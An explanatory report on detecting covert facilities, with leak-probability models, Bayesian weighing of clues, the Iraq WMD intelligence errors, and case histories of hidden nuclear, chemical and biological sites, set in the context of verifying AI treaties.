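| Scandal | People | Years | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
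| The Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The published rates are correct for these inputs. For instance, 30,000 people and six years give 4.09 in a million, the lowest rate, which Grimes used for his main results. At that rate, f is about 0.0202 for 5,000 people, and the risk L over five years is 1 − e^(−0.101), or 9.6 percent. To keep the risk below 5 percent, a group could have about 2,500 members for five years or 1,250 for ten.

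The FBI rate leads to very different conclusions.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in five years, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |

Three cases are far too few to choose between rates that differ by a factor of 60. All three also came to light. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares relying on exposed plots to claiming that all toupees look fake when the good ones go unnoticed. Plots that stayed secret would lower the average rate, but nobody can count them.

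The headcounts bias the estimate the other way, making p too low. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, though far fewer people must have known about the program. If only 300 knew, p would be about 100 times higher. He chose large numbers to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret, and argued that this probably outweighs the bias from studying exposed plots. But he had no data to compare the two errors.

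Grimes's formula also fails when the number of people changes over time, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Some of Grimes's curves show the chance that a conspiracy has already been exposed falling as conspirators die, which is impossible. The journal's editor agreed about the error but replied that the results for groups of constant size still stand. All the figures above are for groups of constant size.

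Grimes treats one leak as the end of the secret, which is another problem when applying the model to covert buildouts. Huawei's network was revealed piece by piece over several years, and the factories kept growing. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as an analyst with a satellite image.

The Shenzhen project offers a rough comparison. If 3,000 people had known about it for six years, the lowest rate would give a 7 percent chance of exposure and the FBI rate 96 percent. The figure of 3,000 is invented, since most of the engineers saw only their own part. The project did leak, which seems to support the higher rate, but it couldn't have been used as an example if it had stayed secret.

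So the model is little use for predicting when a particular project will leak. It is better for comparing projects, because when the risk is low, the chance of exposure rises almost in proportion to both the number of people and the number of years.

### When fewer people know

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose whistleblower programs and staff interviews to check whether states are keeping to an AI treaty. They treat satellite images and other open sources as less robust supplements to these methods. Neither method requires new technology, but whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and AI and robots could reduce that number.

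Suppose 1,000 employees and 200 outsiders know what a plant is for. The outsiders work for suppliers, lenders, the utility and the government. At the FBI rate, the chance of exposure within five years is 72 percent. If machines replace 90 percent of the employees, 300 people still know, and the chance falls to 30 percent. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance falls from 2.4 to 0.6 percent. The number of people who know falls by only 75 percent because automating the plant doesn't remove the outsiders. To reduce the number much further, the builder would have to make its own equipment and power, or deceive its suppliers about the plant's purpose.

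The chance that any one person talks could change too. A builder that needs only 50 people can choose the most loyal and pay them very well. But each of them would probably know more of the plan than an engineer in one of Huawei's isolated teams, so one defector could reveal more. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that fear of the technology may persuade some of them to talk when money or patriotism would not.

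AI might help investigators question those who remain. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse outside. Even at 98 percent accuracy, if investigators interviewed 1,000 employees and five were lying, the system would flag about five liars and 20 honest people, so four out of five accusations would be false.

AI also makes false leaks easier to produce. Mulligan warns that an informant can give a language model real names, job titles and past reports, and get back plausible secrets to sell. In the past, forging photographs and documents usually required an intelligence agency's help. The leaked Yelabuga papers were convincing partly because they were so detailed, but a forger could now produce that much detail in an afternoon.

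## Combining evidence and avoiding false conclusions

Most of the clues so far are weak on their own. A substation may serve neighboring sites, a shell company may be routine, and carburetors may be meant for motorcycles. An investigator can combine several such clues in a short calculation, which also helps explain why some confident conclusions were wrong.

### From clues to odds

Suppose a company has put up a large building that it calls a warehouse, and an investigator suspects it is really a data center. The calculation starts with the prior odds, which are the base rate written as odds. If one such building is a data center for every 200 that are not, the prior odds are 1 to 200.

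Each clue then has a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the clue if the suspicion is true / chance of the clue if it is false

The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by each ratio. Odds of x to 1 equal a probability of x / (x + 1). The chances in this example are invented.

| Clue | Chance if a data center | Chance if not | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
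| None yet | | | | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Images show rows of cooling units | 80% | 4% | 20 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| A permit lists many generators | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A trade record shows network equipment sent there | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The absence of an expected clue is also evidence. Suppose 10 percent of such data centers and 70 percent of other buildings have no visible substation. If the investigator finds none, the likelihood ratio is 1/7, and the probability that the building is such a data center falls from 67 to 22 percent.

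The result also depends on the prior odds, which are often little better than a guess. If they were 1 to 2,000, the three clues in the table would give a probability of only 17 percent. It is worth repeating the calculation with several prior odds before relying on the answer.

### Two clues from one source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. Suppose the investigator learned of the generators from a commercial database instead of the permit itself, and the database's compiler had guessed at them from the same satellite images. The database entry then adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1 instead of 5. The odds become 20 × 4 / 200, or 0.4 to 1, and the probability falls to 29 percent.

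Clues from separate sources can also overlap. A cold-storage warehouse has cooling units and may well have backup generators, so the two tend to occur together in innocent buildings. If a third of the innocent buildings with cooling units also have generator permits, the permit's ratio is only 1.5 once the investigator has seen the images, and the final probability is 38 percent.

An investigator can check whether two clues are independent by tracing each claim back to the person or instrument that first recorded it, and asking whether a single mistake or innocent cause could have produced both.

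### Rival explanations

The denominator of the likelihood ratio covers every other explanation, so the investigator has to list them, including the mundane ones. A clue that is about equally likely under all the explanations does not help distinguish between them, however suspicious it looks. The useful next step is to identify something that one explanation predicts and another does not, then check for it.

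An underground site near Behjatabad, in central Iran, shows how far analysts can get with images alone. On November 19, 2026, *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) described the underground facility (UGF) using Planet's daily satellite images. Lair credited the discovery to Ben-Tzion Macales, who had posted about it on X. Six days later, the Institute for Science and International Security published its own findings, using a sharper image from Vantor, another satellite company.

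Land clearing began between December 7 and 12, 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*, so the site went about 11 months without public notice. A security fence now going up would enclose about 12,000 acres. Lair expects five tunnel entrances and estimates from elevation maps that the tunnels could be 150 or even 200 meters deep, compared with 80 to 100 meters for Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

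Construction at the underground complex in Iran is clearly visible, but the site's purpose is not established. Lair guesses that it is a missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because its entrances and location resemble those of Iranian missile bases. The Institute considers missiles or other major weapons possible and does not rule out a nuclear purpose. Stephen (2026) notes in *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* that the Institute presented no evidence linking the site to Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

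Deep tunnels, guards and an explosives store would be normal under any of these explanations, so they barely help to choose between them. The site's location, 62 kilometers from each of two nuclear sites, is also weak evidence because Iran has many other military sites in the region. The following evidence would be more useful.

| Further evidence | Explanation it would favor |
|---|---|
| Garages and buildings for checking missiles | Missile base |
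| A large substation, with heavy ventilation and cooling | Enrichment plant or underground factory |
| Centrifuge parts or vacuum pumps traced to the site | Enrichment plant |
| Uranium particles in inspectors' samples | Nuclear work or storage |
| A finished site with little equipment or traffic outside | Storage |

Lair is waiting for the missile buildings to appear and says he would reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. A uranium store would be the hardest to recognize, because 440 kilograms of uranium takes up little space and needs almost no power.

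More images may not reveal what is happening inside a site. At Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified tunnel complex near Natanz, CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) combined six years of radar and Sentinel-2 comparisons with recent sharp images. It concluded only that Iran had moved from digging to "probable internal construction". Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that the UN's nuclear inspectors can also see movement there from space but do not know what is happening inside.

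### Confidence in each type of claim

One overall level of confidence would be misleading for a site like Behjatabad. A fair summary in late November 2026 might have been:

| Question | Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Iran is building an underground facility | Very high |
| Size | The fence will enclose about 12,000 acres | Moderate, since it is unfinished |
| Size | Floor space underground | No useful estimate |
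| Owner | The Iranian state | Very high |
| Owner | The Revolutionary Guards | Low to moderate |
| Purpose | Military of some kind | Fairly high |
| Purpose | A missile base | Low to moderate |

The number of news reports should not raise any of these levels. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) gives the same acreage and nearly the same dates as The Jerusalem Post because both outlets took them from the Institute, so they count as one source. Lair used other images, so his work is separate evidence that the site exists. It is less independent as evidence of the site's purpose, because he and the Institute both reason partly from what Iran has built before.

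Exact measurements can also give a false impression that analysts understand a site. Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025) describes a cylinder about 36 meters long and 12 meters across at Taleghan 2, where Iran once did nuclear weapons work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* (2025) still rightly includes the word "possible" in its title.

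The known purpose of a site may not apply to every building on it. North Korea's Chamjin factory has made missiles for decades, and the country's leaders have been photographed there. Yet Höller (2025), in *Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled*, found that outside observers could not explain a new annex to one of the factory's halls.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and was again producing chemical ones. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It also found no biological weapons stockpile.

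The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry the president ordered, explains how the agencies went wrong. Their initial suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and in 1991 its nuclear program had proved far larger than the agencies had believed. But over time analysts began to treat the suspicion as fact and to demand proof that it was false.

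The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the agencies learned about in 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought it more plausible that they were for conventional weapons. It pointed out that Iraq had declared more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy in 1996 and had used very similar ones as rocket casings.

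| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggested nuclear use | Fourteen other countries made rockets from it |
| Wall thickness | Too thick for a rocket | Identical to Iraq's own 81-millimeter rockets |
| Price | "High", at up to $17.50 each | An American maker quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Precision | More than a rocket needed | Also odd for centrifuges, and common when inexperienced engineers copy a design |
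| Quantity | Iraq wanted a great many | Enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, when one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 |

Iraq's purchase of the tubes should not have raised the odds that it had a nuclear program, because it was at least as likely to order such tubes if it wanted rockets. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence of a nuclear program. But their suitability for centrifuges affects only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that Iraq would order such tubes if it had a nuclear program.

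Analysts also rejected ways to find their mistake. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear program. According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, analysts never considered what Iraq would look like without such weapons programs.

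The rocket explanation also had gaps. Shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting cruder Iraqi-made tubes for its rockets while still seeking precise ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group put this down to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

In September 2002, senior officials spoke publicly as if nobody disputed the centrifuge theory. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) says they admitted the dispute only after the institute had revealed the experts' opposition. Even the Department of Energy, which was right about the tubes, accepted on much thinner evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its program. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise, though he denied any political pressure.

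### Trucks in satellite images

The chemical weapons judgment relied mainly on images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots and other sites. Some were tankers of a distinctive type that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts reasoned in three steps:

1. the tankers meant that the cargo was chemical weapons;
2. the number of shipments meant that the army already had these weapons;
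3. Iraq must therefore have restarted production within the past year.

If each of the three steps had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain would have had a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The agencies nevertheless expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. After the war, imagery analysts reexamined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply. The commission notes that the tankers might have carried water or been used to fight fires.

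The apparent increase in shipments may also have resulted only from more frequent imaging. The United States began photographing suspect sites much more often in March 2002, the same month analysts started to notice the trucks. If trucks visit a depot one day in ten, 10 images taken on different days will show them about once and 40 images about four times, even if the traffic hasn't changed. Many of the analysts did not know the number of images had risen, and some depots had no regular earlier images for comparison. An outside investigator who orders daily images after a tip could easily make the same mistake.

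Other evidence seemed to support the images but was not independent. Almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers could not question until 2004. A second informant appeared to confirm his story. Military intelligence had declared the second informant a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his reports, so they still appeared in the October assessment. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was built on confidence about biological ones, so Curveball's inventions also strengthened a conclusion about weapons he had not described.

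### Checking origin and date

Several forged papers described an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In January 2003 the president, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

The UN's nuclear agency recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed the papers. The letterhead was wrong, officials had incorrect titles, and one document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then found that three earlier intelligence reports on the deal had come from the same forged papers, and it withdrew those reports.

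A forger with a language model would probably get the weekday right, so records outside the forger's control are a better test. Examples are a list of who held an office on the day of the signature and the other party's copy of the contract.

Putting a false date on a real satellite image is easier than fabricating an image. In 2014 Russia's defense ministry published images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers around the time of the attack on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry's images were weeks older than it claimed. An image specialist criticized Bellingcat's separate test for signs of editing, but the comparison with commercial images does not depend on that test.

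The ordinary checks on an image are quick:

1. Trace it to whoever first published it, and ask for the original file instead of a screenshot.
2. Get the satellite company's catalog number and look up the place, date and time.
3. Find another satellite's image from about the same date. A new hall or road should appear in both.
4. Compare crops, snow and nearby construction with the claimed date.
5. Measure the shadows. At Behjatabad, a 10-meter building casts a noon shadow of about 15 meters in late December and less than 2 meters in late June.

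These checks also work against AI-generated images, because a forger cannot add an invented factory to the public Sentinel-2 archive. They are weaker for small equipment. A few turbines on trailers may be visible only in one company's high-resolution image, so the investigator has to rely on that company.

### The harm of a false accusation

Wrongly identifying a site as a weapons facility can contribute to an attack on it. Trump said the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it resumed strikes on Iran (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Calling Behjatabad an enrichment plant on the present evidence could endanger the people working there. A false claim about a commercial building does less damage, but the owner may lose customers and a director may receive threats.

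An investigator can weigh this harm against the benefit of exposing a real covert site. Publishing makes sense only if:

probability of being right > harm / (harm + benefit)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the investigator should be at least 90 percent sure before making it. The supposed warehouse, at 67 percent, is well below that threshold. If an investigator published 30 cases like it, about 10 of the accusations would be false.

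Less harmful steps need less certainty. At 67 percent it is reasonable to buy another image, ask the owner for an explanation or request the original permit. The investigator can also publish the well-supported claims and label the rest as guesses. Lair did this for Behjatabad when he stated plainly that Iran was digging and called the missile base his guess.

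## How long hidden facilities have stayed hidden

In 1990, American intelligence agencies were missing most of a real nuclear weapons program in Iraq, the opposite of the mistake they made in 2002. Exposed programs like this are the best evidence of how long a covert facility can stay hidden, because investigators later learned when construction started and how the secret came out.

### Four nuclear sites

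The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not using them for weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well these inspections have worked. The original agreements were designed for monitoring sites that governments declared, and no government is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared site. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under these agreements without the inspectors noticing.

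Iraq looked for a secret way to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. It chose a method based on large electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. In about 1987 it started building a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Western analysts were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts, which the magnet method did not use. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for. An Iraqi defector then described the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program in July. The plant had stayed hidden for about four years and the program for about nine, and both might have stayed hidden longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

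Iran started building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000 or 2001, and the public learned of it within about two years. An exiled opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing the site, which it announced at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA before then. The exiles described Natanz only as a nuclear fuel plant. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to work out that it was for centrifuges.

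Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help and an outer shell that disguised its shape. In 2005 a tip about a project somewhere in eastern Syria led American analysts to search images of the region. They found a large building they could not identify. In the spring of 2007, photographs taken inside it showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it in September. The United States published its evidence the following April. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

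Syria told the IAEA that one suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker notes that the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

Iran built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran said construction began in 2007, but the IAEA saw work in satellite images from 2006 and some activity before that. Iran told the agency about the plant on September 21, 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew of it. According to a report that Baker cites, Iran told the agency only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. The three governments have not explained how they found it.

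### Who told the inspectors

Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used exceptional powers granted by the UN Security Council after the war. Routine inspections were not the main source in any of the four.

The first inspections in North Korea pointed to unreported activity. Measurements at a known site showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

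After the failure in Iraq, governments negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker knows of no country that has tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, but it also means nobody knows how well it would detect a hidden plant. Evaluating countries is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had both the older agreement and the protocol in force.

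### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant

A private group hiding a plant has to hide it from the local police, the land office and the power company, all of which a government would control. The most ambitious known private attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a war between Japan and the United States.

The cult had plenty of money and staff. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) cites Japanese government estimates that it had about $1 billion in assets. More than 300 people reportedly belonged to its "ministry" of science and technology, some of them graduates of leading universities. The cult also owned computer shops, noodle restaurants and other businesses. One of its computer companies reportedly paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years, so the cost of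 a chemical plant would hardly have stood out in the cult's accounts.

In the spring of 1993 Aum began buying materials through a chemical company it owned. The plant was in Satyam No. 7, a building in the cult's compound near Mount Fuji. Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the work on the plant from about November 1993 to late December 1994. Members did almost all of it themselves, so there were few outside contractors to ask questions. Four of those charged admitted helping to build the plant but denied knowing its purpose.

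Prosecutors said the goal was to make 70 tons of sarin, a nerve agent, within 40 days of completing the plant. The largest batch they described was 30 kilograms, less than 0.05% of the goal. An accident then shut the plant down.

The Aum Supreme Truth cult was much better at avoiding the police than at making sarin. Most of the dates below come from Schreiber (2026), *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*.

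| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1994 | Lawyers for the cult's victims tell police that Asahara has been preaching about sarin |
| June 27, 1994 | Sarin kills eight people in the city of Matsumoto |
| July 1994 | Neighbors of the compound complain of a strange smell; police trace chemical purchases to a front company |
| October 1994 | A detective dressed as a hiker collects soil near the plant |
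| Mid-November 1994 | A police laboratory finds sarin residue in the soil |
| January 1, 1995 | The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reports the finding |
| March 20, 1995 | Sarin kills 14 people on the Tokyo subway |
| March 22, 1995 | Police raid the compound |

The police knew a good deal about the plant a year after work on it began, but took four more months to act. Prefectural forces shared information poorly, and the Kobe earthquake and approaching elections distracted them. They were also wary of a religious group that sued readily. Schreiber counts more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of the cult's official recognition in 1989.

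The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that incontrovertible evidence linking Aum to the Matsumoto attack came only after the arrests that followed the Tokyo attack. The lack of such evidence in November would be a good reason for the police not to charge anyone with murder, but it is a weaker reason not to search a building with nerve agent residue outside it.

The delay also gave Aum members in the armed forces time to warn the cult of the police raid, and the Senate staff concluded that this warning led it to attack the subway.

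Neighbors had noticed another part of the program even earlier. In the summer of 1993, people living near the cult's Tokyo headquarters complained of a foul odor, and health officials recorded 41 complaints in one day. The cult refused to let the officials inside. They took air samples and found no obvious danger, and nobody with the power to enter the building understood what the neighbors had noticed. A former member later confessed that the cult had been releasing anthrax.

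Aum bought land in Matsumoto in 1991 through a front company, and the former owner's lawyer asked a court to cancel the sale because the buyer was a dummy company. The three judges hearing the case lived near where the cult released the sarin, and the attack put one of them in the hospital and postponed the ruling.

Closing the big plant would not have removed the danger, because it was already out of service when members made the sarin for the subway attack. They made it in a small laboratory the day before the attack. The cult was also making parts for as many as 1,000 rifles on computer-controlled machine tools. The police said publicly that more than 100 members worked on them. The work had started in July 1994, but the police didn't find a large store of parts until April 1995, after the raids had begun. The parts were in a member's car.

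### A centrifuge workshop in Malaysia

The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold enrichment technology abroad, used a factory that, unlike Aum's building, had nothing obvious to hide from its neighbors. Khan's associate Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a listed Malaysian oil services company.

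The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE became a subsidiary in December 2001. Its order from Tahir was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million), and the company built the factory to fill it, according to the Taipei Times (2004).

According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the factory manager told reporters that SCOPE understood the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The 300 tons of aluminum were of grades that needed no special permission. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, took back his drawings after the workers finished each part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. The factory sent 14 types of component to Dubai in four shipments from December 2002 to August 2003.

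On October 4, 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched a ship called the BBC China and seized five containers bound for Libya. The police list includes about 25,000 parts, among them 2,208 casings, probably enough for about 2,200 centrifuges. The wooden boxes had SCOPE's logo on them. On November 10, American and British intelligence officers told the Malaysian police about SCOPE's factory, and the public learned of it the following February.

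Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had worked with the CIA and had tipped it off about the shipment. If so, the factory was revealed by one of the very few people who knew what the parts were for. The other employees didn't know, so they couldn't have leaked it. Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the seized parts could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge, so a customs officer with an ordinary packing list would have had little chance of recognizing them.

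Some of the equipment still reached Libya after the tip. Tahir told the police that castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier had been on the same ship and continued there. Electrical equipment from another supplier followed two weeks later.

The police account is not neutral, because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The CIA's director had called SCOPE one of the largest plants serving the nuclear black market, and an unnamed Malaysian official told reporters that this was "totally inaccurate". Both may have been partly right, since a factory with 30 workers is small but could still have been one of the largest in a network that bought its parts from many little workshops.

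### Reedley and Las Vegas

In late 2022, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, saw a garden hose improperly connected to a warehouse. The Fresno Chamber of Commerce reports that officials found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with blood, COVID-19 tests and samples of pathogens including malaria, chlamydia and E. coli. The business had reportedly moved in that October, so it went unnoticed there for about two months. Its operators had previously worked in nearby Fresno for years.

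The officer saw at once that something was wrong, but the official response took months. Officials served a warrant in March 2023, according to slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management. KTNV (2026), a Las Vegas television station, reports that federal health investigators met the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, that May and that he gave them a false name. The story became national news in July, and police arrested Zhu in October.

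The city and county had to dispose of the contents under a decades-old city ordinance, at a cost of $350,000. They also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials, but a court has since dismissed the suit, according to an article posted by Rep. Jim Costa's office.

Zhu's purpose seems to have been fraud. He sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million (Lopez, *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley*, 2026). A federal jury convicted him on all 12 counts on May 6, 2026 (Mid Valley Times, *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud*, 2026). He was not charged with making a weapon.

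By then investigators had found a second site. The Nevada slides show that someone had moved material from California to Las Vegas to try to open another laboratory, and then to a house there in late 2023. Think Global Health reports that the garage held more than 1,200 samples, most too degraded to identify. The authorities seem not to have known about them until January 2026, more than two years after the move to the house.

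Think Global Health writes that Zhu's arrest led investigators to the house, while Zhou (2026), in *Infographic*, credits a tip from a house cleaner. The tip is the more likely explanation, because Zhu had been in custody for over two years when the house was discovered. A company linked to him owned the house, so a search of property records in 2023 might have found it much sooner.

Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, argues that the United States needs better oversight of biological research. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and handles no specially restricted organisms may have little contact with federal biosafety officials, so its discovery can depend on a passerby or house cleaner happening to notice it.

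### Ukraine's workshops

Ukrainian arms makers have hidden far more production than any of these groups, though from Russia rather than their own government. Since 2022 they have spread their work over hundreds of workshops so that no single missile can destroy much of it. When the Associated Press visited a workshop run by Fire Point in August 2025, the company was making about 100 long-range drones a day across dozens of secret sites.

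Ukraine still makes millions of small drones a year, even though Russia has satellites, informants and a strong reason to search for the factories. Russia has hit some of them, and Ukraine's security service regularly announces arrests of people accused of passing on addresses. Making the drones takes little more than benches, hand tools and modest machines, which fit in almost any commercial building.

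The Ukrainian government knows about these workshops because it buys much of what they make and can exempt their workers from military service. They are good evidence that dispersed production can survive an enemy's search, but almost none that anyone could hide it from the government of the country where it takes place.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from trucks. Ukrainian agents had reportedly assembled the equipment in a rented warehouse in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the preparations had taken about 18 months. The Russian authorities seem to have learned of the warehouse only after the attack.

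### The delays compared

The delays below run from the start of construction, or from the start of secret use if the building already existed. Several are approximate.

| Site | Size | Until officials outside the project knew | Until the public knew | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Planned for about 90 magnetic separators | 4 years | 4 years | A defector, then inspectors after a lost war |
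| Natanz, Iran | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | Probably under 2 years | Up to 2 years | Intelligence, by an unknown method, or exiles |
| Reactor, Syria | One building about 50 meters square | 4 years to notice, 6 to understand | 6 to 7 years | A tip, an image search and photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | Unknown, probably under 3 years | 3 years | Intelligence, by an unknown method |
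| Satyam No. 7, Japan | One building in a guarded compound | 12 months | 14 months | An attack, purchase records and a soil sample |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | About 30 staff | At most 22 months | 26 months | Probably an informant |
| Laboratory, Reedley | One warehouse | 2 months | 9 months | A garden hose |
| Garage, Las Vegas | More than 1,200 samples | Over 2 years | Over 2 years | Probably a house cleaner |
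| Warehouse, Chelyabinsk | Equipment for 117 drones | Not before the attack | At most 18 months | The attack |
| Workshops, Ukraine | Hundreds of sites | Ukraine knew from the start | Most addresses still secret | Informants, in some cases |

The biggest sites were not found fastest. Governments built all four nuclear sites, and a government can keep outsiders away more effectively than the tenant of a California warehouse can. The private sites were harder to see, but a stranger was more likely to come across them.

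People with access to the site or knowledge of the project helped expose at least half of these cases. A search of imagery played a large part only in Syria, where it started from a tip. Trade and purchase records were most useful once investigators already had a suspect. At two of the sites, the authorities began investigating seriously only after people had been attacked.

### The facilities nobody found

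Like Grimes's set of scandals, the table includes only cases that somebody eventually exposed. This makes hiding look harder than it is and delays look shorter than they are.

Suppose that 100 covert facilities start in the same year and each has the same chance, h, of discovery in any year. Then:

- share found within T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T
- average delay, if everyone waits long enough = 1 / h

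A historian who looks back after five years sees only the facilities found by then. The table dates each discovery to the end of the year in which it occurred.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Found within five years | Average delay among those found | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 of 100 | 1.8 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 41 of 100 | 2.8 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 10 of 100 | 3.0 years | 50 years |

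The historian would calculate a delay of two or three years in every row, even though almost all the facilities are found in the first row and 90 percent are still hidden in the last. The delays in the real cases, mostly one to six years, are therefore compatible with both very good and very poor detection.

A better test is to take a complete list of facilities compiled for another reason and check how many outsiders already knew about. Such a list became available for Iraq after its defeat. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the war, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991. UN inspectors later found more than 20. The planners had therefore listed 10 percent or less of the sites, in a country that American intelligence was watching closely.

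Secret programs can also come to light when a government confesses. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Baker lists South Africa with Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Libya as countries that revealed secret programs, to varying degrees, after their leaders or incentives changed.

Baker gives another reason to think that few successful nuclear programs remain unknown. A country that builds a bomb to deter its enemies or gain prestige usually wants others to know about it. This argument is weaker for abandoned programs, and it does not apply to a group that wants to sell fake medical tests or prepare a surprise attack. Such a group may also close without leaving an archive for a new government to open.

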